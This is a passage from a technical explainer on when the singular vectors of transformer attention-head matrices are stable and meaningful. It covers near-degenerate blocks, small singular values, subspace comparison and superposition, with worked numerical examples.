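The space spanned by a near-degenerate block of singular vectors can be stable even though the individual vectors may be arbitrary. If we extend the earlier example to diag(10, 9.9, 3) and add 0.1 to every off-diagonal entry, the vectors for 10 and 9.9 again turn by about 32 degrees, almost entirely within the plane they share. The plane tilts by only about 1.1 degrees, because the next singular value is 6.9 away. According to Netlib's guide, the bound for the space spanned by any cluster's vectors depends on the gap between the cluster and the nearest singular value outside it, however small the gaps inside.

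The block's total contribution survives as well. If B is the set of directions in the block, the contribution is

Σ_{k∈B} σₖuₖvₖᵀ = W P, where P = Σ_{k∈B} vₖvₖᵀ

P is the projection onto the span of the v's. Rotating the v's within that span doesn't change P, so it doesn't change the contribution either. For a given input, the block writes a definite vector to the residual stream, even if the division of that vector among the singular directions is arbitrary.

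This may be enough for interpretability. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) allow for features that occupy a low-dimensional space spanned by a few singular vectors, and a block can contain such a feature even if no single vector matches it. They also trained a toy attention head to respond to 20 pairs of features, and its singular vectors lined up with the individual features. But they had given each pair a different target strength, from 26 down to 7 in equal steps, and the singular values reflected these targets. If two pairs had shared a target, the head would presumably have had two nearly equal singular values, and the SVD could have returned any mixture of the two features.

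A smoothly decaying spectrum has no obvious place to divide it into blocks. In the 64-value illustration, wherever a block ends, the next value is only 4% away, so the edge of the block is as unstable as any single vector. Directions near the edge can move in or out, but those well inside mostly mix with neighbours that are also in the block. The most natural boundary is after the 64th value, because the gap there is the full size of the smallest non-zero value, 0.6 in this case. This gap separates the head's whole reading or writing space, formed by all 64 directions, from the null space (the inputs that the matrix sends to zero).

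### How to check a direction

A researcher who wants to interpret a particular singular direction can test its stability in four steps:

1. Report its singular value and the absolute gaps to the values on either side. LAPACK has a routine for this, SDISNA.
2. Change the weights slightly and repeat the SVD.
3. Compare the old and new directions, both one by one and as blocks.
4. Rotate the vectors within a block and repeat the interpretation.

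For the second step, the mildest test is to round the weights to a coarser format. A direction that fails this test is useless, but passing is only weak evidence of stability, as the estimates for GPT-2 medium suggest. Adding random noise of increasing size is more informative because it shows how large an error must be to change the direction. Computing the SVD also introduces errors, but according to Netlib's guide, a standard routine returns nearly the exact SVD of a matrix very close to the one supplied, so these errors can be treated as another small change to the weights.

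The most relevant test compares two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* applies Wedin's theorem to weights at successive steps, with the difference between them as E. Pythia is convenient for this test because it has 154 public checkpoints. A singular vector may turn because the head has learned something new. But if the vectors turn a lot between two late checkpoints while the head's behaviour stays the same, that is good evidence that the individual vectors don't matter.

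The comparison in the third step should not match singular vectors by their position in the list. In diag(10, 9.9), adding 0.2 to the second diagonal entry makes it the largest. The singular vectors stay the same but swap positions, so comparing the first vector before and after the change would wrongly suggest a 90-degree rotation. The sign of a singular vector can also flip without any meaningful change.

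Blocks are best compared by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on, until there are as many angles as dimensions. If the columns of U and U′ are orthonormal bases for the two spaces, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles. In the example with diag(10, 9.9, 3), the two planes have principal angles of 0 and about 1.1 degrees.

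All the principal angles are worth reporting. Suppose a block contains the top 20 directions, and a small change makes the 20th and 21st swap places. Nineteen of the principal angles are then zero and one is 90 degrees. Anyone who looked only at the largest angle would conclude that the whole block had changed, when 19 of its 20 directions were still there.

The fourth step repeats the mixing test from the discussion of token lists, but only on directions that a small error could plausibly mix. For head 9.7, this would mean rotating the "their" and "his" vectors together through a range of angles and reading the token lists at each angle. If the lists keep the same theme throughout, the theme belongs to the block. If the theme changes gradually with the angle, a label for one vector depends on a choice of angle that the weights barely determine. If the lists are clear only near the angle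 that the SVD returned, that would be some evidence for the SVD's choice, provided the lists are judged blind.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Another option is to give up on individual directions and compare heads by the whole spaces they read from and write to. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this with a single score, the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles:

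PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ = ‖UᵀU′‖²

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. For two heads in GPT-2 small the score runs from 0, if the spaces are at right angles, to 64, if they coincide. Two random 64-dimensional spaces in 768 dimensions would score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average. Rotating the basis of either space leaves the score unchanged, so ties among the singular values don't affect it. Nor does it change if one rewrites W_V and W_O as W_V R and R⁻¹W_O, because the space that W_O writes to stays the same.

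The paper compares this kernel with the older Composition Score, which multiplies the matrices of two heads and divides the Frobenius norm of the product by the norms of the two matrices. The Composition Score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few of them can dominate it. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs researchers care about.

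In a two-layer model, the kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, both linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. This matches a known mechanism in which previous-token heads copy information from the preceding token, and induction heads use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The Composition Score was large for only one of those pairs and gave noisier results elsewhere.

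In GPT-2 small, the kernel gave high scores between the output of inhibition head 8.10 and the queries of name mover 9.6, as expected from the IOI circuit. The pairs with the greatest overlap between one head's output and another's value input were harder to interpret, and few involved heads with known roles.

The kernel is stable but less useful for finding subfunctions. It gives the same weight to all 64 directions in a space, including those with very small singular values, and doesn't show which of them two heads use to communicate. For example, the inhibition heads' two signals to the name movers would both count towards the same score.

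## What can be learned from directions with singular values near zero?

The projection kernel counts all 64 directions of a head equally, but many studies examine only the directions with the largest singular values. Cho and colleagues kept three per matrix and weighted each by its singular value when measuring how strongly a word lines up with them. Ignoring the other directions is safe only if they do little, which depends on why their singular values are near zero. A near-zero value may be an exact zero that follows from the shape of the head's matrices, a zero that rounding has turned into a tiny number, or a small value that the head really has. In the first two cases the individual vectors mean nothing, but in the third the head may rely on the direction.

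### Exact zeros

Because an OV or QK matrix in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, at least 704 of its 768 singular values are exactly zero. A full SVD still returns a u and a v for each of them. If several non-zero singular values are equal, we can rotate their u's only if we rotate their v's the same way, so that the mixed terms cancel. For singular values of zero, these terms are zero anyway, so we can rotate the 704 u's and the 704 v's independently and still have a valid SVD. This makes even the pairing of u₁₀₀ with v₁₀₀ meaningless. A token list for v₁₀₀ would describe an arbitrary direction that the head can't write to.

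The spaces that these vectors span do mean something. For an OV matrix, the 704 u's span the null space, which contains everything the head can't copy, and the 704 v's span the directions it can't write to. A vector in a random direction has, on average, 92% (704/768) of its squared length in the null space. If the model represented past tense entirely within a head's OV null space, the head could not pass on the information that earlier text was in the past tense. That information could still affect where the head attends, because the QK matrix has separate null spaces for queries and keys.

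Adding the biases doesn't change this much. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) include the query and key biases in the QK matrix by adding the usual extra coordinate, which makes the matrix 769 × 769. Its rank is still at most 64, so at least 705 of its singular values are zero.

### Numerical error

When a computer multiplies W_V by W_O and decomposes the product, the 704 zeros usually come out as tiny positive numbers. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that estimates the rank of a matrix by counting the singular values above a cutoff. For an m × n matrix the default cutoff is

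σ₁ × max(m, n) × ε

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and ε is the relative precision of the number format, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. For a 768 × 768 matrix with σ₁ = 10, the cutoff is about 0.0009 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10⁻¹² in 64-bit. NumPy's documentation also gives a less cautious formula, σ₁ × (ε/2) × √(m + n + 1), which puts the 32-bit cutoff at about 0.00002.

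Both formulas cover only the errors made while computing the SVD. The documentation suggests a higher cutoff if the entries themselves are less precise, as they are when someone has saved the weights in a coarse format. The effect of that rounding can be estimated in three steps:

1. Look up the largest relative rounding error of the format, which is about 0.4% for bfloat16 and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers.
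2. Change every entry of W_V and W_O by a random amount up to that size, and multiply the changed matrices.
3. Subtract the original product and take the largest singular value of the difference. Call it δ.

Rounding can move a singular value by at most about δ, so only values up to about δ could have been zero before rounding.

In the invented spectrum from the discussion of GPT-2 medium, the first 64 singular values run from 10 down to 0.6. If W_V and W_O contribute equally to each value, δ is at most about 0.03 for bfloat16 weights and less than a millionth for 32-bit weights. The smallest of these values is about 20 times the bfloat16 bound, so rounding explains none of the first 64 values in a head like this, even those that look low on a plot.

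Larger errors can make a direction unrecoverable. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) gives a threshold, in a study of noise that developers add during training to protect private data. If the entries of an m × n matrix have independent random errors with standard deviation η, a singular vector whose true singular value is below η(mn)^¼ carries no information about the original matrix, in the limit of large matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the threshold is about 28η. By this estimate, the direction with σ = 0.6 would be lost once the errors reached a standard deviation of 0.022, about half the size of a typical entry in the example. Much smaller errors could still mix it with its neighbours, because the gaps between singular values shrink towards the bottom of the spectrum.

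### What a small direction contributes

Let x̄ be the average of a head's inputs, weighted by its attention. Direction k of the OV matrix then writes

σₖ(x̄·uₖ)vₖᵀ

which has length σₖ|x̄·uₖ|. In a QK matrix, direction k adds

σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s) / 8

to the attention score, also called the attention logit, where r is the residual stream at the query position and s the residual stream at the key position.

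In both formulas the singular value is only one factor. An OV direction with σ = 10 writes 0.5 units if the input's component along u is 0.05, while one with σ = 0.6 writes 2.4 units if the component is 4. The contrast can be greater in a QK matrix, where two activations multiply:

| σ | r·u | v·s | Product | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.5 |

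The direction with the smaller singular value adds 1.5 to a key's attention score, 20 times the 0.075 added by the direction with the larger one. Raising a key's score by 1.5 multiplies the ratio of its attention weight to any other key's by e^1.5, or about 4.5, while raising it by 0.075 multiplies that ratio by only about 1.08.

Layer normalisation limits how large these activations can get. In GPT-2 small, it gives every input a length of about √768, or 27.7, if we absorb its learned scaling into the weights. An OV direction can therefore write at most 27.7σ units, and a QK direction can add at most 768σ/8 = 96σ to a score. This limit is weak because a QK direction with σ = 0.01 could in principle still add almost 1 to a score. The weights alone therefore rarely justify ignoring such a direction.

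### Relative attention

A direction can also contribute a lot to the scores without changing the attention weights, if it adds the same amount to every key's score. If ℓⱼ is the score of key j, the softmax gives that key the weight exp(ℓⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ). Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels.

Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, remove such common amounts by using relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other keys. With m keys,

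ℓ̃ⱼ = ℓⱼ − (1/(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} ℓᵢ

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it is a sum of one term per direction. Before the division by 8, direction k contributes σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·(sⱼ − s̄ⱼ)), where s̄ⱼ is the average of the other keys' vectors.

Here is an invented example with three keys and two directions, before the division by 8. The first direction has σ = 10 and adds the same amount for each key. The second has σ = 1.

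| | "Mary" | "John" | "store" | Relative attention on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with σ = 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Direction with σ = 1 | 12 | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

The softmax gives "Mary" 68% of the attention, "John" 20% and "store" 12%. Deleting the direction with σ = 10 leaves these figures exactly the same, while deleting the other direction makes the attention equal on all three words.

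### Small singular values in Pythia-160M

Franco and colleagues, who also trained a toy head on pairs of features, applied this measure to Pythia-160M. They tested 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the IOI task, using one prompt in which Simon and Andrew are working at a restaurant and Simon gives someone a basketball. In most cases, one to four directions were enough to account for a head's relative attention. The directions with the largest contributions often had some of the head's smallest singular values.

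In a control, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values fixed meant the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions, so the concentration can't be a by-product of the spectrum. The finding is direct evidence against ranking directions by σ, since the contributions are terms in the head's calculation of its scores. But it comes from a single prompt, and its frequency is reported only as "often", without a count.

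Relative attention also has weaknesses. It compares a key with the average of the others, although the softmax depends mostly on the strongest competitors. If three keys have final scores of 1, 3 and −5, the first has a relative attention of 2, yet the second gets 88% of the attention weight. The first token may be a particular problem, because heads tend to attend to it when they have no information to move. If a direction contributes −140 for the first token and nothing for 14 others, it adds 10 to the relative attention on each of those 14. Such a direction helps turn attention away from the first token but doesn't help the head choose between Simon and Andrew.

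A later method drops relative attention for this kind of reason. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) recompute the full softmax as they remove contributions, and conclude that the linear measure had let in spurious components. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, their average circuit shrank from 205 components to 85, partly because they also started to consider each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction separately.

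In GPT-2 small, the number of directions in use varies too much between heads for any fixed number of top directions to suit every case. Franco and Crovella decomposed attention scores on 256 IOI prompts, set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less, and counted the rest as used. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six directions. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, as expected of a head that must check whether two tokens are identical. The same heads used different directions when they were not attending strongly to any one token.

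Xu (2026) found a similar result outside attention heads in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, by changing the final residual stream of ten language models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much. A singular value of the unembedding reflects differences among all the tokens in the vocabulary, whereas a prediction depends on a few plausible ones, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss, so a direction that looks unimportant in most texts may matter a great deal in a few.

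### How many directions do real inputs use?

The best argument for dropping directions is that real inputs leave many of them idle. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, scored each QK direction by

σₖ √(Var(r·uₖ) × Var(vₖ·s))

where the variances are taken across the tokens of each text and averaged over a set of sample texts. They then kept the highest-scoring directions until these made up a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest without retraining.

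In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that finds answers in a passage, keeping 70% of the total score left an average of 29 of the 64 directions in each head. Removing the rest, more than half of the directions, lowered the model's F1 score only from 83.01 to 82.85. F1 here measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Applying the same rule to the four layers before them reduced F1 to about 52.

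Choosing directions by singular value alone did much worse. Sanyal and colleagues used each rule to remove directions from the middle four layers, then tested the model on a second set of questions, about news articles. The original model scored 70.81, compared with 59.77 under the data-based rule and 20.73 under the rule based on σ alone, even though the σ rule kept about ten more directions per head. This supports truncation in some layers, but it is also strong evidence that σ is the wrong basis for choosing which directions to remove.

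The data-based score is correctly zero when all keys have the same component along v, because the softmax cancels an amount common to all keys. However, it is also zero when all queries have the same component along u, even though the direction can still affect attention. Suppose σ = 1, every query has a component of 4, and the keys' components range from 0 to 3. The direction then contributes between 0 and 12 before the division by 8, and makes every query favour the same keys. Using the mean square of r·uₖ instead of its variance would fix this.

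Rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, adds a further complication. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so a direction with constant components can still make a head favour nearby or distant tokens. Sanyal and colleagues accept that their rule is therefore approximate. Applying it to the layers it marked as redundant in Llama-2-7B raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58, compared with 8.11 for four other layers.

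Other researchers have removed small singular values from the individual weight matrices of whole layers. *Small Singular Values Matter* deletes a tenth of the singular values at a time in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values does less damage, but even deleting the smallest does some. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts singular values as large if they exceed the upper limit expected for a random matrix. Removing the large ones from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from 81% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Removing a somewhat larger number of small ones from LLaMA-1-7B lowered accuracy by less than one point on the same test, but by six points on MMLU, a broad exam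 of knowledge.

The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B are the exception in their results. Removing 7,013 of the small singular values, roughly a quarter of those below the limit, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%, again no better than guessing. This shows that singular values aren't safe to delete just because they resemble random noise. It doesn't show that the small values matter more than the large ones, because Dewage and colleagues didn't report removing the large values from these matrices alone.

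These results apply only loosely to single heads. Shrinking a column of W_V and enlarging the matching row of W_O by the same factor leaves the OV matrix unchanged, so a small singular value in W_V need not mean a small one in the OV matrix.

### When to discard a direction

For a head in GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the following rule:

1. Discard every direction after the 64th. Only the spaces that these vectors span have any meaning.
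2. Among the first 64, discard those with singular values below δ, after computing the SVD in 64-bit arithmetic.
3. Measure all the others on data before discarding any. For an OV matrix, record how much σₖ(x̄·uₖ) varies between texts, since a constant part only acts like a bias. For a QK matrix, record each direction's contribution to the differences between keys' scores.
4. Add up the contributions of all the directions you plan to drop, and discard them only if the total stays small, in the extreme cases as well as on average.

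The total effect of these directions matters because small contributions can add up. If 35 QK directions each shift the difference between two keys' attention scores by 0.05 with the same sign, together they shift it by 1.75 and change the ratio of the attention weights almost sixfold. A reasonable limit is a total shift of 0.1, which changes any such ratio by about 10% at most. Using the total also avoids relying on individual singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which are unstable because those values are close together.

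A small sample can be enough for this measurement. When Sanyal and colleagues increased their sample from 100 examples to 19,548, the F1 score after cutting the last four layers of RoBERTa-base varied by only 0.25. A direction that matters only in rare texts needs a larger or more targeted sample. A decision to discard a direction holds only for the kind of text sampled and the version of the model tested. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions made little difference to its final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply.

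## Can a stable singular vector still fail to match a feature the model uses?

A singular vector can have a singular value well separated from its neighbors, contribute a lot on real inputs, and still not correspond to anything the model represents. An SVD always returns perpendicular vectors, but a model's features (the directions or small subspaces that represent something it uses) don't have to be perpendicular. When a head's features overlap, at least some of its singular vectors can't align with them.

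### Two overlapping features

Take a QK matrix that links two pairs of features:

W = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ

All four vectors have length one, y₁ and y₂ are at right angles, and x₁ and x₂ are 60 degrees apart. Queries containing x₁ give higher attention scores to keys containing y₁, and queries containing x₂ to keys containing y₂.

Because the y's are perpendicular, WᵀW depends only on the dot products between the x's. Written in terms of y₁ and y₂, it has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the singular values of W are about 1.22 and 0.71. The singular vectors are

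v₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2,  v₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2

u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√3,  u₂ = x₁ − x₂

The gap of 0.52 is 42% of the larger singular value, about ten times the relative gap at the top of head 9.7's OV matrix. By Wedin's theorem, a change of size 0.05 to W can turn these vectors by at most about 6 degrees. The vectors are stable, but they are sums and differences of the features. Someone labelling the first direction would find a blend of two topics, and the second would seem to contrast them. The vector in GPT-2 medium's head 22.3 with fire at one end and ice at the other might be a contrast the model uses, or it might be the difference between two features that the model uses separately.

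If one link is stronger, the singular vectors match its pair of features more closely. The table gives the angle between each singular vector and the feature it should match.

| Strengths of the two links | Singular values | u₁ and x₁ | v₁ and y₁ | u₂ and x₂ | v₂ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.22 and 0.71 | 30° | 45° | 60° | 45° |
| 3 and 1 | 3.05 and 0.85 | 3° | 10° | 33° | 10° |

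Even with strengths of 3 and 1, u₂ is 33 degrees from x₂, because u₂ must be perpendicular to u₁ and x₂ is not. Mixing in a near-degenerate block is different, because some rotation of the singular vectors recovers the block's features if they are perpendicular. No rotation of u₁ and u₂ can recover x₁ and x₂, because the rotated vectors would still be perpendicular, and x₁ and x₂ are not.

W is not a very good head, because a query equal to x₁ also gives y₂ a score of 0.5. We can remove this crosstalk by replacing x₁ in the formula with the vector that has a dot product of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, and replacing x₂ in the same way. The new matrix, W′, separates the two pairs perfectly. It has the same singular vectors as W but in reverse order, since the difference direction now has a singular value of 1.41 and the sum has 0.82. Both heads use the same features, but SVD does not recover them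 from either matrix.

### More features than dimensions

Feature directions must overlap when there are more features than dimensions. A 64-dimensional space holds at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so a head in GPT-2 small can't give more than 64 features mutually perpendicular directions on either side of its QK matrix. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

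The overlap between any two features can be small. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the Welch bound guarantees only that some pair has a cosine of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

in absolute value. For 128 features in 64 dimensions this is 0.09, or an angle of about 85 degrees. But small overlaps add up. If those 128 features are spread as evenly as possible, the squared cosines between one feature and the other 127 sum to 1, which is as much as its squared cosine with itself.

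A model can tolerate this if most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, f₁ and f₂, that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. Each is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and the model stores f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive numbers as f₁ and negative numbers as f₂ is wrong only when both are present. If the features occur independently, each 5% of the time, this decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50%.

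One singular direction of a QK matrix can also combine two unrelated pairs of features, because its contribution to the score, σ(r·u)(v·s)/8, is positive when both dot products are positive or both are negative. One pair could use the positive ends of u and v, and the other pair the negative ends. This is a good reason to label the two signs of a singular vector separately, as Cho and colleagues did.

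Features may also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions, where rock, paper and scissors share one subspace and heads and tails share another perpendicular to it. Suppose rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line, and a head makes each feature attend to itself with strength 1. The head's singular values are then 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The SVD correctly separates heads and tails from rock, paper and scissors. Within the plane, however, any two perpendicular vectors are equally valid and no such pair can match all three features, so the meaningful unit is the whole subspace.

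Evidence suggests that trained heads superpose features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads with 8 or 16 dimensions to find the one item out of 16 that matched a query on two hidden variables, each with several independent coordinates. Each coordinate interacted mainly with its own counterpart when the head had enough dimensions for all the coordinates, but coordinates of different variables interacted with one another when it did not. Most heads still reached 99% accuracy, perhaps because the softmax amplifies small differences between scores.

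Lee and colleagues also found features of more than one dimension in Llama 3.1-8B. Their prompts put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. The researchers took the SVD of the difference between query–key products for boxes that matched the question in a given respect and products for boxes that did not. An object's position in the list usually occupied two or three dimensions, and its identity nine or ten. Swapping both sets of components between two boxes' keys moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

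The method requires a researcher to choose the property in advance, and that property may not be a unit the model uses. In the toy heads with enough room, training split each variable into its separate coordinates. Even so, if an object's identity takes up ten dimensions of a head, a label on any one singular vector describes at most part of that identity.

### Why alignment might happen anyway

The best case for singular vectors comes from *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, in which Franco and colleagues asked when a head's QK singular vectors should match its features. Their toy model learns the feature directions and the head at the same time:

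1. Each feature is present with a fixed probability, at a random strength between 0 and 1.
2. The model multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to form a token vector.
3. A decoder tries to recover the strengths from the token vector. Its errors are the reconstruction loss, which penalises features for interfering with one another.
4. An attention head compares a query token with several key tokens. The researchers choose which pairs of features should raise the score and by how much, and the attention loss measures how far the head's attention is from this target.

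With 20 features in ten dimensions and no attention head, the features settled into ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. The researchers then added a head that should respond only to one query feature combined with one key feature. After training, its QK matrix had a single large singular value, with u along the query feature and v along the key feature. Those two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18.

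In a run with four target pairs, the singular vectors aligned one at a time, starting with the strongest pair. The first u reached its final position around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted towards a right angle with the first feature. Alignment also occurred with other head sizes, numbers of features and random seeds. Alignment failed when each feature was present only 2% of the time, because the two features of a pair then almost never occurred together.

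Franco and colleagues attribute the right angles to the two losses. Reconstruction improves when features overlap less, and the attention loss need not increase, because the singular vectors can move with the features. Their third theorem proves a version of this for two pairs, where the first pair is already aligned and the head's weights are fixed. If the second key feature can reach the lowest possible attention loss while perpendicular to the first, it must be perpendicular at the optimum. The theorem assumes an explicit penalty on overlap, so it mainly confirms that the penalty works as intended.

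Real models may not have room to make all the features their heads use nearly perpendicular. In the toy model's larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the 40 features that mattered to the head became nearly perpendicular, which left about ten dimensions for the other 60. With a single head, superposition can be confined to the features that head doesn't use, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads sharing 768 dimensions. If each head needed just six query features of its own, there would be 864 of them, too many for all to be perpendicular. There might still be enough room, because heads can share features, and two features can overlap harmlessly if no head needs to distinguish them. The toy model has only one head, so it can't show whether features used by many different heads would become nearly perpendicular.

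Franco and colleagues tested heads with too few dimensions, giving a five-dimensional head up to ten target pairs and a ten-dimensional head up to 20. Most singular vectors still matched one feature each, but the surplus features, those with the weakest targets, all shared the vector with the smallest singular value, and the head could no longer distinguish them. If real heads behave the same way, directions with small singular values are the most likely to hold several features. That would complicate the finding in Pythia-160M that such directions often contribute most to attention.

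In Lee and colleagues' heads, by contrast, the overlap spanned more than one direction. A likely reason is that they fixed the feature directions at random and made all the features equally important, so the directions could not move apart and no feature could displace a less important one. It is still unclear which of the two toy models is closer to a language model.

### What the theorems cover

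The first theorem in the paper keeps the features fixed and trains only the head. Put the query-side features in the columns of a matrix X and let Σ_X = XXᵀ, which Franco and colleagues treat as the features' covariance. Define Σ_Y in the same way for the key side. If only the pair x₁ and y₁ should attract attention, the trained QK matrix is

W* = α (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive number. This matrix has rank one, and its u is the feature multiplied by the inverse covariance, an operation known as whitening. Whitening turns u away from directions that many other features share, so that those features disturb the score less. With x₁ and x₂ at 60 degrees, it turns u until it is perpendicular to x₂, which leaves u 30 degrees from x₁. Only if the features are spread evenly in all directions is Σ_X a multiple of the identity, and then u points exactly along x₁.

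The formal theorem is narrower than it sounds, because the whitening comes from the choice of the "teacher" head whose attention the head learns to copy. The teacher is defined by the formula above, which was chosen as a compromise for the case where no matrix can detect the pair perfectly. The proof shows that the head has to recover the teacher exactly. If two heads give the same attention on every input, their scores can differ only by an amount that is the same for all keys, and if the inputs are varied enough, their matrices must then be equal.

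The theorem also covers only one pair. W′ is the natural extension to several pairs, a sum of such terms. Multiplying singular vectors by Σ_X undoes the whitening for a single pair, but it doesn't unmix the singular vectors of W′. The sum and difference of x₁ and x₂ are eigenvectors of Σ_X, so the multiplication doesn't change their directions.

The second theorem allows the features to be slightly uneven. It writes

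Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X)

for N features in D dimensions, and measures unevenness, or anisotropy, by the operator norm of E_X. The norm must be below 1/2 on both the query and the key side. A further condition makes the theorem stricter. If both norms equal e, let τ = 4e + 4e². The theorem requires τ < 1 and bounds the sine of the angle between feature and singular vector by τ/(1 − τ). This bound is below 1, and so rules out any angle at all, only if e is less than about 0.11.

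To estimate the anisotropy of GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They used the 24,576 dictionary directions in each layer as stand-ins for features and found a norm between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. A norm of 10 means the directions are 11 times as concentrated along the most crowded axis as they would be if spread evenly. Sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several entries, so these figures may be somewhat off, but not by a factor of 100. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for GPT-2 small.

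The guarantee may be much too conservative, so the researchers also tested larger anisotropies. They fixed 20 features in ten dimensions, with the eight relevant to the head at right angles to each other, and stretched all of them along one random direction until their anisotropy matched GPT-2's. They then trained the head on four pairs. Even near the maximum anisotropy, the mean cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75.

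That figure is less reassuring than it looks:

- A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees. In the worked example, u₁ is an equal mixture of two features and has a cosine of 0.87 with each of them.
- The score takes the best match among ten singular vectors. Ten perpendicular vectors chosen at random would score about 0.61 on average.
- Two features can have the same singular vector as their best match, so a high average doesn't show that the vectors separate them.

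Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X raised the cosines, as the first theorem suggests it should. But at the largest distortion, this multiplication pushes almost any vector towards the stretched direction, and a typical stretched feature already has a cosine of about 0.92 with that direction. It would be better to test whether each singular vector responds to its own feature and to no others.

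### Sparse attention scores in real models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can only test indirectly whether singular vectors align with them. If each feature lies along one singular vector, and a head attends to a token because of one or two features, then only one or two singular directions should account for the head's relative attention. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. In the toy model, it appeared during training, and only for tokens that contained features the head attends to.

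They measured it with

S = (mean of |cₖ|)² / (mean of cₖ²)

where cₖ is the contribution of direction k to relative attention. S is 1 if all the contributions are equally large and 1/64 if a single direction out of 64 does everything. In the 12 heads of Pythia-160M that they had tested on the Simon and Andrew prompt, the average S fell over the course of training, much as in the toy model, although some heads stayed far from sparse. In GPT-2 small, across 128 IOI prompts, most heads needed only a few directions to account for their relative attention. Franco and Crovella had earlier found that GPT-2 small's attention scores were also sparse on 256 excerpts of ordinary text, so the effect isn't peculiar to the IOI task.

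In the earlier control, randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the sparsity. This shows that a head's actual singular vectors are special compared with random ones, but not why. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may align with directions that are over-represented among all the features, and a random rotation would destroy that alignment too.

The control rotates everything at once, so it also doesn't test individual vectors inside a near-degenerate block. Suppose a block has two directions with σ = 1. Let the query's components along the two u's be 2 and 2, and let the relative components on the key side also be 2 and 2. Before the division by 8, the contributions are then 4 and 4, which is not sparse. Rotating both pairs of vectors by 45 degrees changes the components to 2.83 and 0 on each side, and the contributions to 8 and 0, which is as sparse as possible.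 The total is 8 either way, and the original and rotated vectors describe the weights almost equally well.

One control would be to rotate the u's and v's of each block together by a random angle and recompute S. If the scores became less sparse, that would be some evidence for the SVD's choice of angle. If S stayed the same, the evidence would support only the block. This check matters more for GPT-2 small than for most models because the singular values of its QK matrices are so closely spaced.

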